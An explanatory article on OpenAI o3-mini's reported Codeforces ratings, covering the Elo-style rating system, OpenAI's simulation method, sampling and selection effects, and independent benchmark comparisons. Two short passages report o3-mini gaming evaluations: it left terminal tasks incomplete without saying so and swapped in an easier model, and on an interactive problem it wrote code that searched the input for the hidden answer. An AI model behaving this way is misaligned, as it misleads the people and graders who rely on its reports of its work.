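# OpenAI o3-mini's Codeforces rating of January 2025

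## What a Codeforces rating measures, and how AI models scored before o3-mini

OpenAI o3-mini is a small, comparatively cheap language model that OpenAI released on 31 January 2025. OpenAI published two ratings for it on Codeforces, the leading website for competitive programming: 2073 from a preview in December 2024 and 2130 from the release. Both are simulated ratings, estimated without entering the model in a Codeforces contest. OpenAI ran it on problems from past contests, worked out where it would have finished among the people who took part, and estimated a rating from those placings.

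Competitive programming is a sport in which people write short programs to solve algorithmic puzzles within a time limit. A group led by Mike Mirzayanov at Saratov State University in Russia built Codeforces. The site's first contest, in February 2010, drew 175 people.

### How a contest works

A Codeforces contest, or round, normally lasts two hours. Contestants see all the problems at once and can solve them in any order. Each problem describes a small, exactly specified task, and the contestant submits a program that reads input and prints the correct output. A typical problem might ask how many pairs in a list of 200,000 numbers meet an unusual condition, and give the program two seconds to run. Checking every pair would take about 20 billion comparisons, which is far too many for two seconds, so the contestant has to find structure in the problem that makes most of the checking unnecessary.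 Most of the difficulty lies in finding that idea, and writing the program usually takes less time.

The site judges each program by running it on hidden tests. Under the formal rules that Mirzayanov posted in the site's early years, the judging system runs only a small set of these, the pretests, during the round and reports the result immediately. After the round, it runs the surviving programs on the full set, and any that fail earn nothing. A contestant who has locked a solution, and so can no longer change it, may also read a rival's program for the same problem and submit an input meant to break it. A contestant gains 100 points for a successful "hack" and loses 50 points for a failed one.

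Points for a problem fall with time and with failed attempts. In a 2024 tutorial on the scoring system, the Codeforces user djm03178 gives the formula for a problem worth x points, solved in minute t of a round lasting d minutes, after w wrong submissions:

max(0.3x, x − ⌊120xt / 250d⌋ − 50w)

The half-brackets mean rounding down. A 1000-point problem therefore loses 4 points a minute in a two-hour round. In an example from the introductory rules on Codeforces, a contestant who solves such a problem after ten minutes, on the third attempt, loses 40 points for time and 100 for the two failed attempts, and scores 860. A correct solution always earns at least 30% of the problem's value, regardless of the time taken or the number of failed attempts.

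Codeforces sorts contestants into divisions by rating so that the problems suit their skill. When Division 1 and Division 2 rounds run side by side, contestants rated 1900 or higher go into Division 1, which has the harder problems. In 2018 Mirzayanov opened Division 2-only rounds to everyone rated below 2100 and added an easier Division 3 for those below 1600. Division 3 rounds rank contestants by the number of problems solved, then by time, with ten minutes added for each wrong attempt.

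### From placings to a rating

A contestant's points in a round decide the order of the final standings and nothing else. The rating system works from that order. It adapts the Elo system, which chess players use to turn wins and losses into a number, to events with thousands of entrants; Mirzayanov, introducing the ratings in 2010, called the method very close to Elo. Each contestant has a rating R, and the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one contestant finishes above the other:

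P(A ranks above B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

When the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. In *Open Codeforces Rating System* (2015), the post that made the formulas public, Mirzayanov writes that a 200-point lead gives the stronger contestant a chance of about 0.75 and a 400-point lead about 0.9. The formula gives similar values of 0.76 and 0.91. Some copies of the formula omit the "1 +" in the denominator, which would give a 200-point lead an impossible probability of 3.2. The constants 10 and 400 are conventions. The course notes for University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) show that, with base 10 and no further scaling, three-to-one odds correspond to a gap of 0.477. Multiplying by 400 turns that into about 191 points.

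The lower of o3-mini's two ratings is 2073, and OpenAI had reported 1650 for o1-mini, an earlier small model. A contestant rated 2073 should finish above one rated 1650 in about 92 rounds out of 100, because the 423-point gap gives a probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−423/400)), or about 0.92.

After each round, the system compares a contestant's actual place with their expected place, or seed, which equals one plus the sum of every other contestant's chance of finishing ahead of them. Before one Division 1 round in 2015, the top-rated contestant, who competes as "tourist", had a rating of 3503 and a seed of about 1.7, while "Petr", rated 3029, had a seed of about 10.7. The system then takes the geometric mean of the seed and the actual place, finds the rating that would have given the contestant a seed equal to that mean, and moves their rating halfway towards it. For example, if a contestant with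 a rating of 1900 and a seed of 100 finishes 25th, the geometric mean is 50. If they would have needed a rating of 2000 to have a seed of 50, their rating rises to 1950. The system then makes small corrections to limit inflation, the tendency of ratings to rise over the years.

*An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) notes that Codeforces and its older rival TopCoder both built custom rating systems that keep the simplicity of Elo but have no academic publication or Bayesian justification behind them, and it proposes a more principled alternative. This has only a modest effect on how to read a single rating. A rating describes how someone places against the other entrants when solving short puzzles under time pressure. Small gaps mean little, since a 50-point lead gives only a 57% chance of finishing higher.

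### Titles, and two meanings of "expert"

Codeforces gives users mostly chess-style titles based on their ratings. Under the list it adopted in October 2015, Pupil starts at 1200, Specialist at 1400, Expert at 1600, Candidate Master at 1900 and Master at 2200. Codeforces has since lowered the Master threshold to 2100, the figure Mirzayanov uses in the 2018 announcement. Grandmaster starts at 2400.

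The site's Expert title therefore does not correspond well to "expert level" in the ordinary sense. In October 2015, 6,911 of the site's 23,168 active users, about three in ten, were Experts or better. The title has since become more exclusive, and OpenAI placed a rating of 1673 at the 89th percentile in 2024. But Expert is still three titles below Grandmaster, not counting International Master. In September 2024, months before o3-mini, o1-mini had already reached Expert with a reported rating of 1650. Of the two figures for o3-mini, one is in the Candidate Master range and the other is in the Master range.

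### The scores before o3-mini

The first AI systems to do respectably in these contests were Google DeepMind's AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2. They generated up to a million candidate programs per problem, then used a hand-engineered procedure to choose ten to submit, according to OpenAI's paper on its own contest results, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). AlphaCode 2 solved nearly twice as many problems as AlphaCode and reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces.

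OpenAI's later results came from reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a check scores the attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Programming contests suit this method because running a program on the tests shows whether it is correct. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* credits the training with teaching o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, to break a task into parts, correct its own errors and try another approach when one fails. OpenAI also trained o1 to write and run code as it worked, so that it could try a draft on the sample cases before answering.

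When OpenAI announced the o1 family in September 2024, it also gave simulated Codeforces ratings for several models. The table lists these ratings with the corresponding Codeforces titles, and includes AlphaCode 2 for comparison. No model held a title, so the titles only indicate the range each rating falls in.

| System | Reported rating | Percentile | Codeforces title at that rating |
|---|---|---|---|
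| AlphaCode 2 | none | 85th | – |
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | Newbie |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | Pupil |
| o1-mini | 1650 | – | Expert |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | Expert |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 1807 | 93rd | Expert |
| o1-ioi, simple filter | 2092 | 96th | Candidate Master |
| o1-ioi, full selection | 2214 | 98th | Master |

GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, did no extended reasoning. By the rating formula, o1-preview, an early version of o1, should outrank GPT-4o about 93% of the time, and o1 should do so more than 99% of the time. OpenAI attributes the jump to reinforcement learning, which is plausible, but these scores alone cannot separate the effect of the training from the effect of letting a model write much more before it answers. AlphaCode 2's 85th percentile would fall between 1258 and 1673 on OpenAI's scale, but only if both companies measured against similar populations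 of contestants.

OpenAI marketed o1-mini as a small, low-cost model, but its rating was almost 400 points above o1-preview's and only 23 below o1's. With a 23-point gap, o1 would finish higher about 53% of the time. The o1-mini figure appears in a Codeforces discussion that the user sberens opened in September 2024. Another participant there summarised OpenAI's announcements and remarked that the names were confusing, since people would expect a "preview" to be stronger than a "mini".

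Contestants in that thread soon tested o1-mini themselves. One gave it five problems that Codeforces rates at 1600, and it solved three on the first try. A contestant rated 1650 should solve a little over half of such problems, so the result is consistent with that rating. But five problems are very few, and the tester could not tell whether the model had access to the published solutions. A problem-setter reported that o1-mini failed the third problem of a Division 2 round they had written, as well as a co-author's second problem. They still thought OpenAI had been truthful, since the model seemed to perform just under 1600 in Division 2 contests with one attempt per problem.

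The last three rows of the table show results for one model, o1-ioi. OpenAI built it for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main world programming contest for secondary-school students, by continuing o1's reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems. The model reached a rating of 1807 in simulated Codeforces contests. Its rating rose to 2092 when OpenAI added a filter to discard programs that failed the public tests, the sample cases that come with a problem. A fuller selection procedure raised the rating to 2214.

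*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes the full procedure as OpenAI ran it for the IOI, where each problem is divided into subtasks that earn separate credit. For every subtask, the model wrote 10,000 programs. It also wrote generators that produced 256 random test inputs, and validators to check that those inputs obeyed the rules of the problem. The procedure then grouped programs that gave identical outputs on all the inputs. Grouping is informative because correct programs must agree wherever a problem has a single right answer, while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways. The system ranked the groups by a score that combined a learned estimate of each program's quality with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the public tests. It submitted programs from the best groups first, beginning with the hardest subtasks, and stopped working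 on a subtask once it had full marks.

Selection of this sort raised o1-ioi's Codeforces rating by 407 points, and the simple filter alone accounted for 285 of them. By the rating formula, o1-ioi with the filter would finish above o1-ioi without it about 84% of the time, and with the full procedure about 91% of the time, although the trained model was the same. A simulated rating therefore depends on the model, the number of programs it may write, and the method for choosing among them. Comparing two models' ratings without knowing those conditions can mislead by several hundred points, more than the width of the Candidate Master band.

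OpenAI also entered o1-ioi in the 2024 olympiad itself under the human contestants' conditions, with ten hours to solve six problems and at most 50 submissions for each. It scored 213 out of 600 points, at the 49th percentile. Choosing 50 submissions per problem at random from its candidates would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection procedure, the model scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the selection procedure hadn't found enough of them within 50 submissions per problem.

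## What OpenAI reported for o3-mini in December 2024 and January 2025

OpenAI first showed ratings for o3-mini on 20 December 2024, in the last of twelve daily livestreams. Most of the stream concerned o3, a larger reasoning model, and neither model went on general release that day. OpenAI opened o3-mini to outside safety researchers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company planned to launch it around the end of January. The software developer Simon Willison recorded in *Live blog* (2024) that OpenAI's chart showed simulated Codeforces ratings for o3-mini of 1697, 1997 and 2073 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. This setting controls how much reasoning the model generates before it answers. Higher levels generally give better answers, but the user waits longer and pays for more text.

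By the time OpenAI released the model on 31 January 2025, the three ratings had risen to 1831, 2036 and 2130. Willison (2025) listed them that day in *OpenAI o3-mini, now available in LLM*, citing the system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes alongside a model. The table compares the two sets of ratings and gives the corresponding Codeforces titles.

| Model | 20 December 2024 | 31 January 2025 | Change | Title at that rating |
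|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1258 | 1258 | 0 | Pupil |
| o1-mini | 1650 | 1650 | 0 | Expert |
| o3-mini, low effort | 1697 | 1831 | +134 | Expert |
| o1 | 1891 | 1891 | 0 | Expert |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 1997 | 2036 | +39 | Candidate Master |
| o3-mini, high effort | 2073 | 2130 | +57 | Candidate Master, then Master |
| o3 | 2727 | – | – | Grandmaster or higher |

Only the high-effort rating crossed a title boundary, rising from 2073 to 2130, past the Master threshold of 2100. The change of title makes the difference look larger than it is, since under the rating formula a contestant rated 2130 finishes above one rated 2073 about 58% of the time.

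The effort setting affects the rating more than the choice between the December and January figures. In the January figures, moving from low to medium effort adds 205 points, enough to finish above the low-effort version about 77% of the time. Moving from medium to high adds another 94, enough to finish above the medium-effort version about 63% of the time. The second gain may be smaller because extra thinking brings diminishing returns, or because high effort adds fewer tokens (the short words or parts of words that models read and write) than medium does. OpenAI has not disclosed how many tokens each level uses, as *Reasoning in High Gear*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out.

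OpenAI (2025) describes o3-mini at medium effort as matching o1 on Codeforces on its release page, but the January ratings put it 145 points ahead, a lead that means finishing higher about 70% of the time. At low effort, o3-mini comes within 60 points of o1. The full o3's December rating of 2727 is 654 points above that of o3-mini at high effort. With a gap that large, the lower-rated contestant finishes ahead in only about one round in forty.

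### Why both figures stayed in circulation

The written description of the Codeforces chart on OpenAI's release page still gives o3-mini's December rating, 2073 for high effort. This looks like a leftover from an earlier draft, because the description of another chart on the page also doesn't match the chart. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the description gives 48.9%, while the chart that The Decoder, an AI news site, reproduced from the release shows 49.3%.

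The system card doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI had already replaced the version containing the Codeforces ratings with one that doesn't mention them when Willison checked on release day. OpenAI went back to 2073 in a later chart for its gpt-oss models.

OpenAI is not known to have explained why the figures differ. The most plausible reason is that it tested a later checkpoint, a version of the model saved further along in training, but this is an inference. In the current system card, OpenAI (2025) distinguishes a "near-final" checkpoint from the launched one, which gives the inference some support. Both have the same base model, and the launched version adds small improvements from post-training, the stage that follows initial training on large amounts of text. OpenAI still had outsiders trying to break the near-final checkpoint's safeguards on 4 January, two weeks after the preview,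 so the model in the December chart is very unlikely to have been the launched one.

The other ratings in the table support the same conclusion. If OpenAI had rerun every model on different contests or with a different calculation, the ratings of o1, o1-mini and o1-preview should have changed too, and they did not. But OpenAI may have copied the older models' ratings from one chart to the next, in which case their stability is not evidence about the method.

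On LiveBench, a separate benchmark with a coding section, o3-mini at medium effort scored 72.3% in December, behind o1's 76.6%. OpenAI's January release page shows o3-mini at medium effort ahead of o1, even with o1 at high effort. An improved checkpoint would explain both changes, but so might a change in the questions, which LiveBench replaces periodically.

A new checkpoint does not obviously explain why the rating rose 134 points at low effort but only 39 at medium. OpenAI may also have changed how long the model thinks at each level, which would affect the levels unevenly. Some of the difference could also be chance, because the model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on another.

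OpenAI's figures for its older models had shifted before. It rated o1 at 1673 in September 2024 and at 1891 in the December preview. Within hours of the preview, a reader asked about the discrepancy in a Codeforces thread started by the user Qingyu. GPT-4o's rating rose from 808 in September to 900 in the first version of the o3-mini system card. The current card says that OpenAI takes comparison values from the latest versions of its live models, so they may differ slightly from the values published at launch. That could explain GPT-4o's 92-point rise, but o1's 218-point rise is more than a slight difference.

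The better Codeforces rating to cite for the released o3-mini is 2130, as the 2073 rating is for the preview version. Both ratings apply only to high reasoning effort.

### What "small" and "cheap" meant

OpenAI calls o3-mini a small model but has never disclosed its parameter count, the number of values a model learns in training and the usual measure of its size. The model's speed and limited factual knowledge are consistent with a small model. In OpenAI's tests at medium effort, it took 7.7 seconds on average to respond, compared with 10.16 for o1-mini. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it answered 13.8% correctly at high effort, compared with 47% for o1 and 39% for GPT-4o, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*. Limited general knowledge matters little on Codeforces, where the problem statement supplies all the facts and the solver needs only to know algorithms and be able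 to reason with them.

OpenAI had not announced prices at the preview, so a second chart, which plotted rating against cost, used o1-mini's cost as a stand-in for o3-mini's and o1's for o3's. At release, o3-mini cost $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. That was about 93% less per token than o1, at $15 and $60, and about 63% less than o1-mini had cost, at $3 and $12. OpenAI later lowered o1-mini's prices to match, and its *o1-mini* page lists $1.10 and $4.40.

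A price per token does not by itself give the cost of solving a problem, because a reasoning model writes far more than the user sees. OpenAI hides o3-mini's chain of thought but charges for it as output. Suppose, for illustration, that a hard contest problem takes 20,000 output tokens, most of them hidden reasoning:

- o3-mini: 20,000 × $4.40 / 1,000,000 = $0.088, or 8.8 cents
- o1: 20,000 × $60 / 1,000,000 = $1.20

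The two models may use different numbers of tokens on the same problem, and higher effort uses more. But o3-mini would have to write about 273,000 tokens to cost as much as o1's 20,000-token attempt in this example. A single o3-mini response is limited to 100,000 tokens, including hidden reasoning, and that many tokens cost 44 cents. A single attempt by o3-mini at any effort level would therefore cost less than o1's.

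o3-mini's price advantage over GPT-4o is less certain. GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, more than twice as much as o3-mini, but it wrote no hidden reasoning. An answer from o3-mini could easily cost more than one from GPT-4o, since using about 2.3 times as many output tokens would cancel the difference in output price. Tasks that needed little reasoning cost little anyway. Willison paid 3.4 cents to have o3-mini summarise a long online discussion, which took 18,936 input tokens and 2,905 output tokens.

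OpenAI made o3-mini available in the free version of ChatGPT, the first time free users had access to one of its reasoning models. The free version ran at medium effort, the setting with the reported rating of 2036. Paying users could also choose high effort. Plus and Team subscribers got 150 o3-mini messages a day, three times their previous allowance with o1-mini, and Pro subscribers had no limit. OpenAI initially restricted developer access to selected customers in its upper usage tiers, which required at least $100 of past spending.

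### DeepSeek-R1, eleven days earlier

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaper competitor, DeepSeek-R1. It is an open-weight reasoning model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. DeepSeek published it under the MIT License, which permits commercial use, and charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens through its own service (DeepSeek, 2025). The 20,000 output tokens in the example above would cost 4.4 cents, half as much as on o3-mini.

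The Decoder thought o3-mini's price was probably a response to DeepSeek. The release date probably wasn't, because Altman had announced an end-of-January release a month before R1 came out. OpenAI could still have set the price after R1 came out, but no evidence from inside the company shows whether it did.

DeepSeek's technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports a similar Codeforces rating of 2029 for R1, above 96.3% of human participants. Taken at face value, that is level with o3-mini at medium effort and 101 points below o3-mini at high effort. With a 101-point gap, o3-mini would finish higher about 64% of the time.

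However, the two companies' ratings are not on a common scale. DeepSeek's test used problems from ten Division 2 contests and test cases written by experts. It gave o1-mini a rating of 1820, 170 points above OpenAI's own figure. If DeepSeek's method added 170 points to every model's rating, R1 would be near 1860 on OpenAI's scale, about level with o3-mini at low effort. One shared model is too little evidence for that conversion, but it shows that a 101-point lead across the two companies' charts means very little.

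R1's rating also depended heavily on the choice of contests. The model card for a later version, which NVIDIA reprints, lists the original R1 at 1530 on Division 1 contests, 499 points below the figure in the paper. A model that reliably solves easy and medium problems but almost never solves hard ones will place much better among Division 2 contestants than among Division 1 contestants, even though a rating should in principle allow for Division 1's harder problems, because everyone else in the contest faces them too.

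DeepSeek's paper gives ratings for R1 at several stages of training. The last intermediate version had a rating of 1746, and a final round of reinforcement learning raised it by 283 points to 2029. Late training could plausibly explain the 57-point difference between o3-mini's two figures as well.

### Contest problems and engineering work

The system card also has results for o3-mini on tasks closer to a software engineer's job, and they vary enormously.

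o3-mini did best on the tasks that most resemble a contest. On 18 coding problems from the question bank OpenAI uses to interview research engineers, it solved 92% on a single attempt, more than any of the o1 models. OpenAI warns against reading too much into this because the interview questions take about an hour, while real machine-learning research projects take from a month to more than a year.

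SWE-bench Verified is somewhat closer to ordinary work. Each task gives the model the code of a real software project and a reported problem, and the model has to change the code so that the code passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI used 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and ran o3-mini with two scaffolds, the software that shows a model files and applies its edits. With Agentless, a publicly available scaffold, o3-mini resolved 39% of the tasks, fewer than o1's 48%. With an internal scaffold that let it edit files and debug its changes repeatedly, it resolved 61%, although OpenAI ran that test on a slightly different, non-final checkpoint. The release chart gives a third result, 49.3%. As with o1-ioi's Codeforces rating, much of the score depends on what engineers build around the model.

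On the most realistic test, o3-mini completed none of the tasks, while o1 completed 12%. OpenAI based the tasks on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, written by its employees. It gave each model the code as it stood before the change and a description of what was needed, then checked the result with hidden tests.

OpenAI suspects that the cause was poor instruction following and confusion about how to call tools. The model was supposed to use a Python tool, but it kept trying to use a "bash" tool, which runs operating system commands and did not exist in the test. It did this even though the prompts contained several examples of the correct format and it received feedback about the error each time. The conversations grew long, which probably hurt its performance further.

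If OpenAI is right, the 0% is weak evidence of whether o3-mini could have written the code, and the 61% on SWE-bench Verified suggests that it could sometimes do comparable work with tools that suited it. Failing to use the tools provided was still a serious weakness, because an engineer needs them to finish the job. Codeforces problems don't test for this weakness, since a contestant only has to submit one finished program.

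Despite that zero, o3-mini was the first OpenAI model to be rated "Medium" for model autonomy. The category is one of four in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for tracking severe risks, and covers whether a model could acquire resources, keep itself running or speed up AI research without human help. The possible ratings were Low, Medium, High and Critical, and the policy allowed OpenAI to release models rated Medium or below once safeguards were in place. OpenAI based the Medium rating mainly on SWE-bench Verified, which it took as evidence that o3-mini could competently carry out well-specified coding tasks, and did not cite the Codeforces rating.

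OpenAI did not rate o3-mini High because it did poorly on tests of open-ended research. One of them, MLE-bench, uses past competitions in which entrants build and train machine-learning models. With ten attempts at each competition, the older o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37% of them, more than ten percentage points ahead of o3-mini. In another group of tests, o3-mini had to complete longer jobs in a computer terminal, such as setting up a server to run the language model Mistral 7B. The automatic grader sometimes passed its work, but OpenAI's staff reviewed those attempts and did not count them as passes because o3-mini had left major parts undone without saying so. In several cases, it had substituted an easier model for the one requested.

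## How the rating was estimated, and how far outside tests support it

OpenAI has not published the method behind o3-mini's Codeforces ratings. Its release page lists the results but not how many attempts the model made at each problem or whether it could run code. The closest account is an appendix to the February 2025 paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which covers o1, o1-ioi and o3. Applying that account to o3-mini is an inference, but it has some support because the paper's rating for o3, 2724, is almost the same as o3's 2727 on the December chart that introduced o3-mini.

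### From contests to a rating

OpenAI used twelve contests held between 23 December 2023 and 30 August 2024. It calls them Division 1 contests, but eight were combined rounds that also admitted Division 2 contestants and opened with much easier problems.

All twelve contests took place after o3's training data ended. This reduces the risk of contamination, where test problems or their solutions appear in a model's training data and the model could recall an answer instead of working it out. As a second check, OpenAI searched for the problems using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that a reworded copy would also show up as a close match. The contests should have been new to o3-mini as well, since its training data ended on 30 September 2023 according to *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of recent contest problems.

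For each problem, the model could submit ten programs. OpenAI ran them on the full set of hidden tests, with limits on time and memory, and counted the problem as solved if any of the ten passed. To check its own grader, OpenAI also submitted solutions for the hardest problems to Codeforces.

Points on Codeforces depend on speed, so OpenAI had to decide how fast the model was. It gave the model the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. For example, if the model solved a problem on its second submission, and the three people who also failed once before solving it had scored 700, 800 and 950, the model would get 800. Its total score across all the problems determined its place in the contest.

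OpenAI then looked for the rating that made these placings most likely under the rating formula. Suppose a model beats two people rated 1800 and 2000 and loses to one rated 2200. For any rating R, the likelihood of this outcome is the product of three chances:

L(R) = P(R beats 1800) × P(R beats 2000) × P(2200 beats R)

- R = 2000: 0.760 × 0.500 × 0.760 = 0.289
- R = 2146: 0.880 × 0.699 × 0.577 = 0.355
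- R = 2300: 0.947 × 0.849 × 0.360 = 0.289

The likelihood peaks at about 2146, which is the model's estimated rating. At that rating, the formula predicts an average of two wins against the three people, which matches the model's actual result. OpenAI did the same with all the contestants, averaging so that larger contests did not count for more. When it applied the method to human contestants, the results matched their known ratings.

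OpenAI used a different method to rate GPT-4, so the two models' ratings are not comparable. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI tested the model on ten contests and allowed ten attempts per problem. It then kept updating the rating, as if the model had repeated the same performance, until the rating settled. In about half of the simulations, the model solved nothing and got a rating of zero, which pulled the average down.

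### What selecting among samples adds

Researchers describe the effect of repeated attempts with pass@1, the chance that a single attempt solves a problem, and pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts does. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

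OpenAI gave o3 a further advantage by generating 1,162 programs for each problem and using a learned scoring function to choose which ten to submit. One of the problems was 1975D, which Codeforces rates at 1700, far below o3's rating. Only 9 of o3's 1,162 programs were correct, so ten programs chosen at random would have included a correct one about 8% of the time. With the scoring function, the first three submissions failed and the fourth passed, and OpenAI counted the problem as solved.

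OpenAI lists the same data for all 102 problems. Adding up the success rates shows how much of the result came from repeated attempts and selection.

| Programs submitted per problem | Problems o3 solves, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| One, chosen at random | about 46 on average |
| Ten, chosen at random | about 62 on average |
| Ten, chosen by the scoring function | 73 |

OpenAI has not disclosed how many samples it used to rate o3-mini or whether it ranked them, which is the most important gap in what is known about the rating. In a test by Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, o3-mini used an average of 18,230 tokens per problem, which cost 8 cents. Generating 1,162 samples of that length would cost about $93 per problem. If OpenAI rated o3-mini this way, the rating describes a much more expensive system than the one its customers used.

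### Objections to the method

Human contestants see only the pretest results during a round, so they cannot replace a program that later fails the full tests, whereas OpenAI's models could. OpenAI could not reproduce the human conditions exactly because it did not know which tests were pretests. It replies that pretests in Division 1 are usually strong, so a program that passes them will usually pass the full tests, and that its models rarely needed many submissions. Its data support this reply, since o3 needed only one submission for 62 of the 73 problems it solved. But the scoring function had already picked that submission from more than a thousand programs.

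A model can also work on every problem at once, while a person has to take them in turn. OpenAI's method was fairly conservative on this point, because it used the median human scores to reduce the model's advantage. OpenAI says that o3's real thinking time on a large computing cluster would have given it a higher rating. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues estimate that ratings that assume unlimited typing speed are 200 to 300 points too high.

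Before OpenAI published these details, the Codeforces user raoxj (2024) had argued in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* that speed could explain much of o3's rating. raoxj pointed out that people usually solve problems at their own level late in a contest, when those problems are worth less than 60% of their original points. A model could match their scores by solving easier problems immediately, without solving the hard ones.

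raoxj took eight recent contests and worked out what a model would need for a performance of 2727 if it solved each problem in the first minute and without mistakes. In the three rounds for Division 1 alone, it would have to solve the problems rated 1600 to 1700 every time, and those rated 2100 to 2400 about 70% to 80% of the time. It would not need to solve any problem rated 2700. Adding one failed submission per problem raised the required success rates somewhat but did not change which problems the model had to solve.

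OpenAI's use of median human scores greatly weakens this argument, because o3 got no credit for answering in the first minute. In OpenAI's results, o3 also solved very hard problems. With the scoring function, it solved 8 of the 11 problems rated from 2700 to 2900, whereas a person rated 2700 would be expected to solve at most half of them. With a single attempt at each, however, it would have solved only about three. raoxj was right that a model with a high performance rating may not reliably solve problems at that level, but for o3 the main reason was selection among samples, not speed.

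OpenAI left out one contest because it contained an interactive problem, which was inconvenient to grade. In an interactive problem, the contestant's program exchanges messages with the judge's program instead of receiving all its input at the start. These problems are a known weakness of OpenAI's small models. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, o4-mini, the successor to o3-mini, had a rating of 2116 overall at high effort but only about 1500 on interactive problems. o3-mini, also at high effort, sometimes didn't try to solve them. In one case, it wrote a program that looked for the hidden answer in the input, where it appears only during local testing or when another contestant tries to "hack" a solution. Leaving out the contest probably helped OpenAI's models, but one contest would not have changed the average much.

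OpenAI's ratings for its older models are also inconsistent. Besides the figures already mentioned for o1 (1673 and 1891) and GPT-4o (808 and 900), Willison noted a rating of 1841 for o1 in the first version of the o3-mini system card. The 1841 may be a copying error, as it differs from 1891 by one digit. If 1673 is right for o1, o3-mini at medium effort leads it by 363 points instead of 145, enough to finish higher in 89% of contests.

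### Ratings from outside OpenAI

Outside tests show that o3-mini was strong for its price, but the closest independent rating is 1777, well below OpenAI's figures. The tests differ from OpenAI's in several ways, which could explain much of the gap.

The first large independent test came out just before o3-mini, so it covers o1-mini but not o3-mini. *CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, tested models on problems from 54 contests held from May to November 2024. A bot submitted the models' programs to Codeforces after the contests were over, so the site's own hidden tests decided whether each program was correct. Each model had eight attempts per problem and lost points for failed attempts but not for time. o1-mini received a rating of 1578, ahead of about 89% of human participants and 72 points below OpenAI's figure of 1650.

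Zheng, Cheng and colleagues tested o3-mini on 584 problems, mostly from Codeforces and major olympiads. They collected the problems as the contests took place, so that no solutions were online yet. o3-mini had one attempt at each problem and could not run code. They treated each problem as an opponent with its own rating, then calculated the model rating that best explained which problems o3-mini solved, so speed played no part. o3-mini's rating of 1777 put it in the top 4.9% of human contestants. It solved 77.5% of problems rated up to 2000, 16.9% of those rated between 2000 and 3000, and none above 3000. They do not give the model's effort setting in the main results, but they call it "o3-mini-high" in the appendix, so its rating should probably be compared with OpenAI's 2130.

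The two tests also give ratings for different types of contest.

| Contest type | o1-mini, eight attempts | o3-mini, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Division 4 (easiest) | 1792 | 1646 |
| Division 3 | 1906 | 1923 |
| Division 2 | 1541 | 1597 |
| Division 1 | – | 1537 |
| Divisions 1 and 2 combined | 1197 | 1492 |
| Overall | 1578 | 1777 |

o3-mini's overall rating is higher than most of its ratings by contest type, probably because they come from different sets of problems. The published success rates are all multiples of 1/71, which suggests that the overall rating comes from a subset of the 584 problems.

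Both models did best in Division 3 and worst in combined rounds. That widens the gap with OpenAI's results, because its twelve contests were all Division 1 or combined rounds. If OpenAI used the same contests for the small models, o1-mini's 1650 should be compared with 1197, not 1578, and o3-mini's 2130 with ratings of around 1500. But OpenAI also had an earlier set of mostly Division 2 problems, which it used to track progress during training, and o1-mini's rating may have come from that set. On Division 2 contests, Alibaba's result for o1-mini is only 109 points below OpenAI's.

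The number of attempts could explain the whole 353-point difference between o3-mini's ratings of 1777 and 2130. When Zheng, Cheng and colleagues gave o4-mini ten attempts instead of one at medium effort, its rating rose 541 points, from 1793 to 2334. OpenAI's figure for o4-mini was 2719, with multiple attempts and the ability to run code. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues attribute the remaining gap of 385 points mainly to running code, although they did not test this directly.

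Their comparison of 125 failed submissions from o3-mini with 125 from people of similar rating makes that explanation plausible. o3-mini made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms but 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. Its programs also failed the sample inputs printed with the problem in 45 more cases than the human contestants' programs did. A model that could run its code would catch many of these failures before submitting, much as OpenAI's simple filter did for o1-ioi.

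A third test, by the Chinese company ByteDance, placed o3-mini ahead of both DeepSeek-R1 and Google's newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Seed1.5-Thinking*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2025) used twelve recent Codeforces contests and reported the share of problems solved, because they considered Elo ratings from different studies not directly comparable. o3-mini, apparently at high effort, solved 50.9% of problems on an average attempt and 67.5% with eight attempts, compared with 32.0% and 45.0% for R1 and 40.3% and 56.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, o3-mini was 335 points ahead of R1 but behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, so only its lead over R1 is well supported.

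### How much a rating varies by chance

Codeforces users tried o3-mini as soon as it came out, with mixed results. One user gave it the first five problems of the most recent round at high effort. The model solved the first in 72 seconds and the second in 137 seconds, then failed the other three. Another user had it solve the third problem at low effort on the first try. These trials are anecdotes, and they don't show that low effort was better, since results vary by chance between attempts.

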